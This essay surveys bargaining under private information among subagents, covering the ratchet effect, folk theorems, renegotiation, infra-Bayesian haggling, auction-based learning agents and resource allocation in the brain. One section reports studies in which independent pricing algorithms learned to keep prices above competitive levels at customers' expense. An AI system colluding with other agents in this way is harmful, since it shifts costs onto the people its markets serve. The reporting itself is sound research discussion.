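When the two sides concede at different rates, the loss falls as stubborn types become rarer. If the probability of being stubborn is one in a million, the first side concedes immediately about 94% of the time, and the loss is below 0.01. Abreu and Gul prove that the loss approaches zero as the probability of stubbornness does, provided that the two concession rates differ for every pair of possible demands and neither side's probability of being stubborn shrinks much faster than the other's. The symmetric example, with one possible demand on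 each side, is therefore an exception.

If each side can choose from a rich set of demands, the loss also vanishes for equally patient sides, because each gains by choosing a demand that is almost compatible with the other's. In the limit, side i gets a share of

rⱼ / (r₁ + r₂).

Equally patient sides split the surplus in half, and a side with half the other's discount rate gets two-thirds. If every possible share is within ε of some available demand, the loss in the limit is at most 4ε. So two subagents should settle quickly if they can fine-tune their demands and are almost certainly flexible. Delay is more likely if each can make only one crude demand, such as insisting on the whole evening.

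### The ratchet effect

A party can also hold out to hide how much it values a deal. If a party accepts a high price today, the other side may charge it a high price again tomorrow. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The colluding firms with persistent costs had a similar motive for wanting their rivals to think their costs were high.

Suppose Ann names a price on each of two Saturdays, and Ben can only accept or refuse. Everyone knows that lending the car costs Ann £30. Borrowing it is worth either £60 or £35 to Ben, with equal probability, and only he knows which. Let δ be 0.9.

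If Ben's value is redrawn for the second Saturday, Ann asks for £60 both times, and Ben accepts whenever the car is worth that much to him. The expected gain is £15 a week, or £28.50 in total after discounting.

If Ben's value stays the same, accepting £60 on the first Saturday means paying £60 on the second as well. If a refusal would convince Ann that the car is worth only £35 to him, he could save £25 next week, which is worth £22.50 today. He would then accept no more than £37.50 on the first Saturday. But Ann knows this, so his refusal isn't fully convincing. In equilibrium she asks for £60, and Ben refuses one time in five when he values the car at £60. After a refusal, Ann still finds it worthwhile to ask for £60 the following week. The bluff only prevents some good trades on the first Saturday, which reduces the total expected gain to £25.50.

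Persistent values can also increase the pair's total gain. Suppose lending costs Ann nothing, and the car is worth either £60 or £20 to Ben. With fresh values, Ann would again ask for £60 each time, for a total gain of £57. With a permanent value, she does best to ask for £24 on the first Saturday, which is low enough that Ben accepts if his value is high, rather than hiding it. Ann then knows his value and can set a price he'll accept on the second Saturday, so the total gain rises to £66. But Ann expects only £48 instead of £57. The ratchet effect always weakens her bargaining position in these examples, but the pair loses only if hiding prevents more trades than learning makes possible.

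### Cycles of hard and soft demands

What Ann learns also goes out of date over a longer relationship. In *Repeated Bargaining with Persistent Private Information*, Kennan (2001) analysed a seller and a buyer who negotiate one contract after another. The surplus is either large or small, and it sometimes changes between contracts. Only the buyer sees its size.

If the buyer accepts a hard demand, the seller learns that the surplus is large and, because it is probably still large, makes another hard demand. If the buyer refuses, the seller becomes pessimistic and makes a soft offer that any buyer would accept. The seller learns nothing when the buyer accepts a soft offer, but the surplus may have recovered since the refusal, so after several soft offers the seller is optimistic enough to try a hard demand again.

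For example, suppose the surplus stays the same from one contract to the next with probability 0.9, and the seller makes a hard demand once the chance of a large surplus exceeds one-third. After a refusal, this chance is 10% at the next contract, then 18%, 24%, 30% and 34%. The seller therefore makes four soft offers before the next hard demand.

The soft price falls during such a run. A buyer with a small surplus could refuse a soft offer to show that times are still bad, and so restart the run. Refusing becomes more tempting as the next hard demand approaches, so the seller has to offer better terms to prevent it. However long the pair have dealt with each other, they still lose a deal whenever the seller makes a hard demand and the surplus is small.

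The working-paper version by Kennan (1997) applies the model mainly to labour contracts, in which a union sells labour and only the employer knows what it is worth. Kennan wanted to explain a pattern reported in a project summary published by the National Science Foundation (1994), in which the chance of a strike is about 40% if the previous contract followed a short strike, but below 20% if it followed a long strike or none. The low rate after a long strike fits the idea that refusals lead to softer demands. But the figures show only that past disputes help to predict later ones, and private information is one possible reason among several.

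### What a binding rule adds

Without a binding rule, repetition tends to raise efficiency when others are unsure how a party will behave, can see what it does, and gain by responding to it. A patient firm, for example, can earn its customers' trust this way. Repetition tends to lower efficiency when one side doesn't know what terms the other would accept and can use each answer to demand more next time. The loss is largest if types persist, because what a party reveals today stays relevant for longer.

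A binding rule can remove the borrower's reason to hide how much he values the car. In the example where lending costs £30, suppose Ann commits in advance to charging £35 on both Saturdays. Ben's answer then no longer affects next week's price, so he takes the car whatever it is worth to him. The total expected gain rises from £25.50 to the first-best of £33.25.

Ann would not agree to this commitment without payment, since her share would fall from £25.50 to £9.50. If Ben doesn't yet know what the car will be worth to him, he can offer her £20 in advance, and both then expect to do better than they would without the commitment. He would pay nothing if he already knew that the car would be worth only £35 to him on both days, as with the entry fees in repeated trade.

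## Whether learning subagents reach an efficient arrangement

Ann and Ben would both gain from a binding price agreed in advance, but it doesn't follow that they would ever agree on one. The statement that repeated dealing leads to efficiency can mean three different things:

- An efficient arrangement exists in which no subagent gains by departing from its own part.
- Such an arrangement is stable, so the subagents keep to it even when they can renegotiate or form groups.
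- Subagents that start without such an arrangement will find it.

Most of the results so far concern existence. Stability and discovery need separate arguments, and the evidence for discovery is the weakest.

### What patient subagents can sustain

Folk theorems describe all the outcomes that patient players can sustain in a repeated game. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 2008, reprinted from 1986) proves one for players who know each other's payoffs. With two players, or with more under a mild condition, any individually rational combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. A combination is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure whatever the others did.

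*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to players who can't see each other's actions, only a public result that depends partly on luck. Its main condition is that the results must help show who departed from the plan. If a project goes wrong in the same way whichever partner was lazy, the group can only punish both, which wastes value. If it goes wrong in different ways depending on who was lazy, the group can shift payoff from the likely culprit to the other partner.

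This framework covers private types if a subagent's hidden action is defined as its rule for turning its type into a report. Escobar and Toikka note that when types are drawn afresh each period, the 1994 theorem implies that patient players can get arbitrarily close to the first-best.

Changes in future shares can replace payments, as they do when subagents trade favours, and these changes can be small if the subagents are patient. Suppose a subagent can gain 1 tonight by claiming to care strongly. At δ = 0.99, lowering its average payoff by about 0.01 per evening from then on cancels the gain, while at δ = 0.9 the reduction has to be about 0.11. The reduction follows every strong claim, honest or not, so it works as a payment would. If the other subagent receives what this one gives up, the pair loses almost nothing.

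*Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2015) extended this method to types that persist. This is harder because a subagent's present type affects how much it values future shares. But as with the balanced team mechanism, that effect stays limited if types keep changing, while the value of the relationship grows with patience. If the subagents are patient enough, shifts in future shares can therefore outweigh the effect of a present type.

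In a draft of the same paper, Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2013) show that if types are independent and private, patient players can approach every efficient combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than a certain minimum. This requires that the other players can detect a departure and identify who was responsible, and that every type eventually recurs. If actions don't affect how types change, how persistent types are doesn't change what players can achieve in the limit, although it may affect how much patience they need.

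The draft also covers correlated types, which let subagents check each other's reports. In one example, the first player knows how many rounds remain until a particular event happens to the second player. Everyone can verify the first player's report, but only by waiting to see when the event happens.

These theorems establish that suitable strategies exist, but some are elaborate. Barron (2017), in *Attaining efficiency with imperfect public monitoring and one-sided Markov adverse selection*, studies a case in which one player has a persistent private type and no player sees another's actions. The informed player might break a rule because it privately expects to do well under the punishment. To prevent this, Barron divides time into blocks and lets the events of one block affect play only many blocks later. If a type has a 0.9 chance of carrying over each period without a fresh draw, the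 chance that it lasts 50 periods is about 0.5%, so today's type barely helps predict how much a punishment will hurt by then. Two subagents would be unlikely to arrive at this schedule by accident.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that cooperation in large groups also depends on how the players' discount rate compares with the amount of information that monitoring provides per player. If the discount rate is high relative to that information, every equilibrium gives payoffs consistent with players who care almost only about the present. If the rate is low enough, and each player is equally likely to be monitored in every period, a folk theorem holds. To sustain cooperation, a mind with thousands of subagents would therefore need either very patient subagents or a lot of information about what each one does.

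### The same theorems support waste

Suppose that each evening, each subagent chooses whether to insist on its own plan. If exactly one insists, it gets its way, which is worth 3 or 1 to it as before. If both or neither insist, they waste the evening. Patient subagents can earn a combined average of nearly 2.5 per evening by following an arrangement such as Escobar and Toikka's.

The subagents can also both insist every evening and get nothing. This is an equilibrium because a subagent that gave way would only hand the evening to the other. In another equilibrium, they waste nine evenings out of ten and toss a coin for the tenth, which yields an average of 0.2 per evening. Folk theorems show that patient subagents can sustain totals from just above 0 to just below 2.5, divided in many ways, because each subagent can secure only 0 for itself in this game.

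Ignoring each other's reports is also an equilibrium. A subagent has no reason to report honestly if the other won't believe it, and no reason to believe reports that aren't honest. Game theorists call this babbling. Two babbling subagents who decide each evening by coin flip get 2 per evening and never find out that they could get 2.5.

More patience makes more good arrangements possible but doesn't remove these bad equilibria, since insisting every evening remains an equilibrium at every δ. Whether the subagents end up in a good equilibrium depends on what they expect of each other, which folk theorems take as given.

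### Can the subagents renegotiate?

One argument for efficiency is that subagents stuck in a wasteful equilibrium could agree to leave it. If both would gain from sharing the evenings, one can propose taking turns and the other has good reason to accept.

But renegotiation can also undermine good equilibria. In the earlier example of a cartel with permanent costs, the threat of a price war deters undercutting, but once a war starts, every firm would expect to earn 5 more by calling it off and sharing the market equally again. If the firms foresee this, the threat no longer deters undercutting.

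Some punishments avoid this objection because they redistribute value without destroying it. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2006) discusses equilibria in which the players' prospects are efficient after every history. The players never unanimously prefer another equilibrium, because any change that helped one would hurt another. A subagent that broke the rules would lose influence to the others, who would refuse to restore it. Such an arrangement is stable once in place, but this doesn't explain how the subagents would reach it.

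Private types make it harder to agree on a change, because a proposal can reveal something about whoever makes it. Suppose Ann offers to lend Ben her car each week at a fixed price of £30, and both know that lending costs her £10. Ben's value for the car never changes, and Ann thinks it is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £60. If the car is worth £28 to Ben, he doesn't borrow it, and they miss a gain of £18 every week. Ben could propose a price of £20, but he would propose the same if the car were worth £55 to him. Ann expects to gain £10 a week at £30, since there is a one-half chance that Ben would accept. At £20 the chance rises to two-thirds, but her expected gain falls to £6.67, so she refuses.

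Waiting for Ben to refuse £30 wouldn't help Ann, because of the ratchet effect. If a refusal permanently lowered the price to £20, then at δ = 0.9 Ben would refuse whatever his type, and she would learn nothing from the refusal.

Sometimes a party does best by revealing nothing. In an example from Hörner and colleagues, one player knows which of two situations holds, and the other wants to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. If the informed player reveals the situation, the opponent can hold the payoff to 0, whereas the informed player can secure 1/4 by acting at random. This example is one of pure conflict, so there are no joint gains to lose, but subagents whose interests partly conflict may also withhold information for fear of how the others would use it.

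The problem is smaller if private information is revealed later. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study parties whose private information becomes public or verifiable by the time they carry out the agreement. Ann and Ben could then agree on a price that depends on what the car turns out to be worth. As bargaining frictions vanish, agreements reached in sequential equilibrium become interim-efficient under mild conditions, meaning that no other feasible agreement would be better for some types without being worse for others. This result doesn't cover subagents whose values nobody else can ever check.

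Subagents that can read each other's decision procedures may be able to rule out the worst failures. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies changes to the players' strategies that are certain to make everyone better off. A related post, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describes a guarantee that mutually transparent agents will avoid any outcome worse for all of them than every efficient outcome, provided each chooses what is best given its beliefs.

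This guarantee rules out only outcomes that are worse for both subagents than every efficient outcome. In the evening game, an efficient outcome can give one subagent every evening it cares about and leave the other with nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't exclude an outcome in which both get nothing, because the second subagent does just as badly in that efficient outcome. If quarrelling also lowered each subagent's utility by 1, so that both ended up with −1, the guarantee would exclude it. The guarantee covers only games in which the agents know each other's utilities and possible strategies.

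With three or more subagents, an agreement among some of them can hurt the rest. Ali and Liu (2026) point out that the usual theory of repeated games lets only individuals choose actions, while theories of matching and voting often let groups act together. Suppose three subagents divide 3 units of control by majority vote. No subagent can overturn an equal split alone, but any two can vote to take 1.5 units each and leave the third with nothing. An arrangement can therefore be stable against individuals but not against pairs.

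### Haggling as a way to learn

The post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops an idea by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, about how learning agents might reach efficient outcomes without first agreeing on an equilibrium.

A Bayesian learner can learn to predict another agent only if it gives some initial probability to that agent's actual behaviour. Two equally complex agents can't in general each consider a complete model of the other. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem by allowing hypotheses that leave some things open. For example, a hypothesis might specify that the other agent will cooperate on even days but leave its behaviour on odd days open. An agent that adopts this hypothesis plans for the worst that could happen on odd days.

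Each agent in the post has a finite list of hypotheses and repeats these steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
2. Among these, select the ones under which it could get the highest payoff.
3. Choose one of them at random, with probabilities set by its initial beliefs.
4. Follow the best policy under that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then start again.

The agents therefore begin with very optimistic expectations and lower them when experience proves them wrong. No experience can contradict the hypothesis that anything might happen, so an agent always has at least one hypothesis left.

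The post illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each agent starts by expecting to get 3 every time, which can't happen for both. They lower their demands, and if they do so at the same rate, the first demands they can both satisfy are 2 each.

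If one agent lowers its demands faster than the other, it ends up with less. For example, when its demand has fallen to 1.5 and the other's to 2.25, they can settle into a pattern where both cooperate three times out of four and the other agent takes advantage of it the fourth time. If one agent lowers its demands much sooner than the other, it may accept a safe payoff of 1 before they find a way to cooperate, and both are then likely to end up with 1.

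Agents with compatible demands must also start cooperating at the same time. The post uses "password" hypotheses for this, under which, if one agent plays a particular sequence of moves, the other will play its part in a beneficial pattern for as long as the first does. Each agent tries one password after another. If both happen to finish a password at the same moment, neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis, and the cooperation lasts. When the pattern has several steps, the agents must also be at the same step.

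*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least nearly the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. The proof doesn't establish whether two such agents cooperate. The post conjectures that two players settle either close to an efficient outcome or on one in which one player gets only what it could have secured alone. In a review included with the post, Kosoy, who supervised the work, calls the argument for convergence informal and says that it isn't yet a rigorous conjecture.

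The model also has no hypotheses involving chance. An agent must always be able to return to the starting point of a hypothesis, which excludes partners who never forgive a betrayal. The agents need not know each other's payoffs, but those payoffs never change, and nobody reports a type. In the evening example, two haggling agents might learn to take turns, which would give them 2 per evening. To get 2.5, they would have to learn a rule that depends on how much each cares that evening, and each would need a reason to report this honestly.

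The post also does not show that its agents have the right incentives. An agent that gives up its ambitious hypotheses more slowly tends to get a larger share, if the two agents still reach a deal. So anyone who could choose an agent's initial beliefs would be tempted to make it stubborn, and two stubborn agents could go a long time without a deal, as in the models of feigned stubbornness.

With more than two players, haggling can fail to reach an efficient outcome. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They could get 3, 3 and 1. If they all start at 3 and lower their demands together, Alice and Bob get 2 each once they ask for 2, and Charlie gets nothing. The haggling stops there, with a total of 4 instead of 7.

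In another example, each of three players names a partner. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two name each other, all three get 1/3. Every player tries to get 5/12, and eventually two of them pair up. Before anyone knows who will be left out, each player's expected payoff is 5/18, less than the 1/3 each would get if nobody tried to form a pair.

### Parts that bid for control

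Experiments with learning agents test more directly whether subagents discover an efficient arrangement, but the results depend heavily on the rules the agents learn under. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) built single decision-makers out of simple, specialised agents that bid in auctions for control, each learning to serve its own interests. They designed the rules so that the best solution to the overall problem is also a Nash equilibrium among the agents, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

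Suppose a task has two steps and only the second earns a reward, worth 10. A subagent that can do the first step has no reason to do it unless it gets paid. An auction can provide that payment by selling the right to do the second step and giving the proceeds to the subagent that did the first. If two equally skilled subagents can finish the task, they will bid the price up to 10, so the first subagent has a good reason to begin. If only one can finish it, that subagent may pay nothing in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the first subagent may then never start.

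Even when the parts have an efficient equilibrium, they may also have inefficient ones. Suppose that acting now is worth 10 to one part and 4 to another. If both bid what acting is worth to them in a second-price auction, the first part wins and pays 4. In another equilibrium, the second part bids 12 and the first bids 0. The second part then wins for free, and the first would have to pay 12 to win instead.

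Learning can help the parts escape this bad equilibrium. If the first part occasionally tries a bid of 10, it loses nothing, but the second has to pay 10 for something worth 4 to it. The second part therefore has reason to lower its bid. Learning helps here only because the auction charges the second part for blocking the first.

Chang and colleagues also report potential advantages for transfer learning, the reuse of skills from one task in another, because a society of parts can keep some of its members when the task changes. Their work supports the idea that self-interested parts can learn to act as one competent agent. However, the designer aligned local and overall interests from the start by setting both the rules of exchange and each part's rewards. Subagents with their own preferences would need another source for such rules.

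### Learning to cooperate without being told to

Pricing studies provide better evidence of cooperation that nobody designed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys work in which independent learning algorithms repeatedly set prices and end up charging more than they would under competition. Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) found this in simulated markets, and Assad and colleagues (2024) found it in a real one. The sellers gain at their customers' expense, as in Athey and Bagwell's cartel.

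It is less clear that these algorithms learned the kind of arrangement that folk theorems describe. According to Hadfield and Koh, work by Abada and Lambin (2023) and by Dou and colleagues (2024) suggests that prices may be high because the algorithms stop exploring some strategies too early and never learn that undercutting would be profitable.

This can happen even with a very simple learner. Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price. Both earn 10 if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If the prices differ, the firm with the lower price earns 14 and the other earns 2. Each firm tries each price once, in random order, and then permanently keeps the price that earned it more.

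| What happens in the two trial periods | What each firm earns from the high price | What each firm earns from the low price | Price that both keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both try the prices in the same order | 10 | 6 | High |
| They try them in opposite orders | 2 | 14 | Low |

Half of such pairs end up with high prices, although neither firm has threatened the other or even noticed that it has a rival. If each firm tries each price twice before choosing, only one pair in six ends up with high prices, and if each firm tries each price three times, one in twenty does. With enough tries, almost every pair ends up with low prices.

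This kind of cooperation is fragile because it lasts only while neither firm experiments again. It also gives the firms no way to respond to private types. A shared high price is like equal sharing in Athey and Bagwell's model. To divide the work efficiently, the firms would also have to learn to report their costs honestly and repay favours, which is much harder than keeping a price high.

Studies of bargaining leave a similar gap. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which large language models bargained in a way that broadly matched the theory of alternating offers. In Rubinstein's standard version of that theory, both sides know each other's preferences and patience, and they agree immediately. Matching this prediction shows strategic skill, but not that the models could overcome the distrust that private values create.

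Hadfield and Koh also warn that people who choose an agent's preferences may try to make it less eager for a deal, because a less eager bargainer gets better terms. If everyone does this, the agents may destroy much of the surplus they were meant to share. As of December 2025, Hadfield and Koh had found few tests of how well AI agents perform in groups, and they cited evidence that language models lack stable preferences. Without stable preferences, it is hard even to say which outcome would be efficient.

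In Leon and Etesami's nearly efficient auctions, the bidders' private values change over time, but the seller does the learning and sets the rules, so the bidders don't have to work out an arrangement themselves.

There is strong evidence that efficient arrangements exist for patient subagents whose types keep changing, and reasonably good evidence that some of these arrangements would be stable between two subagents. Learning has produced cooperation in simple settings without a designer, and nearly efficient outcomes with private types when a designer supplied the payment rules. Neither result shows that subagents with changing private types would work out such rules for themselves.

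One could test this directly with the evening example by starting two learning agents with no quota, credits or referee, and letting each see only its own value for the evening. An average total of 2 would mean they had learned to avoid quarrels, perhaps by taking turns. Only a total clearly above 2 would show they had also learned to give way according to how much each cared.

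## Whether the conditions hold inside one mind

Ann and Ben can walk away from each other, pay in pounds and remember who borrowed what. The parts of a mind may lack some of these abilities, but they may have others that neighbours don't, such as inspecting one another directly. Researchers in agent foundations disagree about how much this helps.

### Would capable parts leave gains untaken?

Wentworth, who wrote *Why Subagents?*, argued about this with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Soares later published a stylised version of the exchange, and Wentworth said it didn't misrepresent him in any important way.

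Soares made up an example to illustrate Wentworth's position. Two traders, Alice and Bob, receive two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. If each can veto, Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second, although accepting both would leave the pair with two more peppers and no fewer mushrooms. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents doesn't generally behave like a single agent. Nobody can drain the group of resources, but it passes up certain gains.

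Soares replied that capable agents would accept both offers, and Alice would then hand Bob a pepper, so that each gained one. Agents who value resources would try hard to open side channels for such deals. Even if they couldn't trade with each other, they could agree in advance. Suppose they know an offer is coming that will give one of them $1,000,000 and cost the other $1, with each equally likely to gain. Both then expect to do better by promising to accept whichever offer arrives.

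Wentworth answered that no such argument will make the pancreas and the thalamus start trading energy with each other. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation, but he saw this as a sign of their limits. Wentworth wanted a theory that describes people as they are, because he hopes to use it to work out what they value. By the end they disagreed more about which minds the theory should cover than about the facts.

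Neither of Soares's solutions has to deal with private information about values. A side channel is a bargaining procedure, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. If Alice can't tell how much Bob wants a pepper, greater intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes Bob better at misstating how much he wants it. The advance agreement is more promising because they make it before either has private information. Capability therefore helps if it lets parts make agreements early, bind themselves or prove what they say.

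One reader of the exchange added that parts of a mind may care about very different things. A deal between such parts has to pass through intermediaries, each of which must gain something from its own step. With effort, a mind could arrange one important deal of this kind, but not every such deal at once.

### Why a weighted sum may not be enough

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, made private information central to the argument. In the standard account, several agents that each maximise a utility function should merge into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo considers two agents who care only about how much cake they get, and for whom twice as much cake is twice as good. A weighted sum gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest outside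 incentive could decide who does. The two could toss a coin before merging, but the loser would have good reason to back out.

More basically, nobody can calculate the sum without knowing the utilities. In general, each agent has to ask the other, and the other can lie. Ngo concludes that subagents that can't guarantee each other's honesty should adopt an incentive-compatible procedure. His simplest example is cake-cutting, in which one agent cuts and the other chooses. For a whole mind, he suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and votes to settle values. He calls the proposal vague and tentative.

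A procedure that protects each side can still waste a lot. Suppose half of a cake is chocolate, which is all Alice likes, and the other half is vanilla, which is all Bob likes. If Alice knew this, she would cut between the flavours and both would get everything they wanted. If she doesn't, her safe choice is to put half of each flavour in each piece, and both get half of what they wanted. Bob could tell her that he only likes vanilla, but he would say the same if he planned to take the chocolate. Cake-cutting also isn't strictly incentive compatible, because a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can often gain by cutting unevenly.

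Some readers defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that if cake is sometimes cheaper to make for Alice and sometimes for Bob, a merged agent with equal weights would always make the cheaper cake, and both would expect more cake than from a fixed split. Another argued that merging agents should want an outcome where neither can gain without the other losing, and that, coin tosses aside, reaching such an outcome means maximising a weighted sum. Ngo replied that this may require one party to hold all the power and use it partly for the other's benefit, which it would have little reason to keep doing once it had the power.

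Both sides can be right. As with quotas, the parts may choose a plan because it maximises a weighted sum, and that plan may later shift influence between them to keep their reports honest.

### Shared fate without shared aims

Another reader questioned whether parts of a mind resemble separate agents at all. The parts of an animal live or die together and pass on their genes together, so evolution should have made them cooperate far more than two individuals would. If every part wanted only what was best for the whole, no part would have a reason to lie.

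However, selection for the good of the whole doesn't always produce parts that aim at it. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system may contain conflicting selfish agents, even if the system has a single purpose. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compared a population whose decision-making modules form a hierarchy with one whose modules are fully connected. The hierarchical population grows faster in the long run, and internal conflict persists in evolutionary equilibrium.

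Both results come from models. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* adds a simulation in which artificial agents had to keep several bodily variables in balance. It reports that the agents built from subagents, one for each need, satisfied their overall needs better. None of this work measures conflict in a living brain.

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) suggests why selfish parts might be useful. A part that gave way whenever another needed a resource more would have to get information about the other's needs, or be able to send detailed information about its own. Either would take extra neural connections, which use a lot of energy. A part that just takes what it needs can be much simpler.

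Shared fate is therefore a reason to expect arrangements that serve the animal reasonably well, but that doesn't mean we should expect its parts to be honest. An arrangement that helps the animal survive also may not be first-best for its parts, because the first-best counts what each part values.

### Brain systems that compete for resources

Alonso and colleagues also model how a brain might divide a limited resource among such parts. A coordinator shares a fixed supply among three systems to maximise their total performance. It knows how much the system that controls a simple movement needs. The other two systems handle tasks such as language or vision, and each alone knows its own need. Each of the three systems does worse the further it falls short of its need and gains nothing from a surplus.

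The systems can't pay each other, so the coordinator can't charge for a larger share. If asking for more always brought more, every system that was short would exaggerate its need. The best rule therefore lets each system take what it needs up to a cap that depends only on what the other system asks for.

In one of the paper's examples, the movement could use the whole supply, the other two needs are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the loss from a shortfall is its square. Each of the two privately informed systems can then always have 0.2. If one of them needs less than that, the other's cap rises to

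1/3 − 2/3 × (the smaller need),

which is about 0.27 when the smaller need is 0.1. The movement gets the rest.

When the tasks are easy, this rule favours the informed systems too much. If each task needs 0.15, each gets all of it, and the movement falls short by 0.3, a loss of 0.09. A fully informed coordinator would leave each of the three short by 0.1, for a total loss of 0.03. When both tasks are hard, the rule gives them too little. Averaged over all cases, the loss is about 20% larger than with full information. Giving one system strict priority would make it about 60% larger.

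The coordinator can carry out this rule without asking for reports. It sends resources to all three systems at steady rates, and each system uses them until it has enough. When one stops, the coordinator redirects that system's flow to the others. The rule requires no patience, reputation or favours, and a system needs no information about the others or even about how much it will need in total.

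The measurements behind the model support only some of its assumptions. When people do two tasks at once, they respond more slowly and make more mistakes, and their brain activity is lower than the sum of the activity for each task alone. Both findings are consistent with a limited resource. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are usually more active during two tasks. This is consistent with some kind of coordinator, although Alonso and colleagues say the exact role of these regions is uncertain. Alonso and colleagues infer private information from the slow and limited connections between brain areas.

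Conflicting goals aren't necessarily evidence of conflicting agents, either. Baylor College of Medicine's press release *Beyond yes or no* describes a study in Nature of how the human brain continuously balances competing goals, but a single decision-maker with several goals would also have to balance them. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* describes a person in conflict as one agent with incompatible interests, in whom a reflective level of the mind regulates the impulsive and executive systems. Such an agent needs no bargain between selves, but its reflective level may still lack information that the lower systems have.

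### Identity, patience and changing types

Repetition helps only parts that expect to meet again. A part concerned with food could last a lifetime. In Alonso and colleagues' model, however, a system consists of whichever neurons are working on a task, and the same neurons may belong to a different system for the next. A system that disappears with its task can't benefit later from cooperating now. The problem also arises for whole people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that someone too fragmented over time to have lasting concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices.

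Parts that do last may still be too impatient. Alonso and colleagues think it least likely that brain systems look ahead at all. Even if they do, interacting many times a second wouldn't be enough. In the earlier symmetric example of repeated trade, types had to change faster than the parties discounted the future, however often they traded.

Suppose a craving discounts so steeply that a reward loses half its value with every ten minutes of delay, a rate of about 0.07 per minute. If the craving lasts half an hour on average, its type changes at a rate of only 0.03 per minute. Two parts like this can't trade efficiently. But if two parts take a week to discount a reward by half, and their moods change about once a day, their types change at ten times the rate at which they discount. They could trade efficiently if they had a way to compensate each other.

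Lasting priorities are harder to trade over than moods. If one part cares about a career and another about a family, and the strength of each concern changes only once in twenty years, both parts would have to discount the future by less than 5% a year for trading to work. A mind that settles everyday conflicts well might therefore still handle conflicts between its deepest priorities badly.

### Currency, memory and enforcement

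Alonso and colleagues found no sign that brain systems can compensate each other. In their model, the energy these systems compete for would make a poor currency, because a system with enough for its task gains nothing from more. Parts could instead trade time in control of behaviour, but these would be favours whose value depends on the recipient's type, and the balance of influence between the parts might drift.

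Trading favours also requires a record of past favours that limits later claims. But in Alonso and colleagues' model, a system that needed a lot last time gets a higher cap this time, because the coordinator expects the task to stay difficult. This could explain why people are slower and make more mistakes just after they switch tasks. Experiments have found that effect, but they found it before the model appeared, and a fixed penalty for switching would also produce it.

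In the model, the coordinator can safely give higher caps to systems that needed more in the past, because it learns what each system really needed once the task is over. If it saw only the claims, a system that looked ahead would exaggerate its needs now to get a higher cap later. The effect of memory on honesty therefore depends on what the mind remembers, and lying is pointless when it remembers true needs. A coordinator can also use a record of claims to enforce a quota, but treating past claims as evidence of present needs encourages systems to lie.

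A mind has no court to enforce agreements between its parts, so the parts need some other way to bind one another. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of a person who locks the refrigerator at night and puts the keys where their midnight self will be too lazy to look. The evening self doesn't need the midnight self's agreement, because it changes what the midnight self can do. But the lock enforces only what the evening self wants, so it stops the midnight self from eating even if it really needs food.

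### When a part cannot leave

If a part can neither leave nor block the joint action, the participation constraint disappears. Parts that can make transfers to each other then don't need repeated interaction, because the transfers devised by Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet make even a one-time bargain efficient without a subsidy.

In the car example, Ann or Ben would refuse these payments on their worst days, when they expect to lose £5. A part of a mind that couldn't refuse would take the loss, and the pair would get the full average gain of £10. A mind whose every decision is efficient could still treat one of its parts badly, because a part that had its worst type every time would keep losing.

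In between are parts that can refuse, but at a cost. The VCG mechanism has a deficit of £10 in this example and leaves the worst types with nothing. If refusing costs each part R, the mechanism can charge each of them a fee of up to R before any type refuses. The fees cover the deficit if

2R ≥ £10, or R ≥ £5,

which is half the average gain. Repeated dealing solves the same problem by making refusal expensive, because a party that refuses loses its future gains. If refusal is expensive in a mind for some other reason, its parts don't need a long future together to bargain efficiently.

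All this assumes that the parts can make transfers. The systems in Alonso and colleagues' model can't leave either, but they still fall short of the first-best because they can't make transfers.

It's unclear what refusal would mean in a mind. A part could withhold its work, as when someone sits down to write a report and can't concentrate. The part that wants sleep could block a decision if it controls the evening by default. A craving could keep interrupting until it is satisfied. A part that loses an argument in the morning could wait until it has control in the evening and undo the plan.

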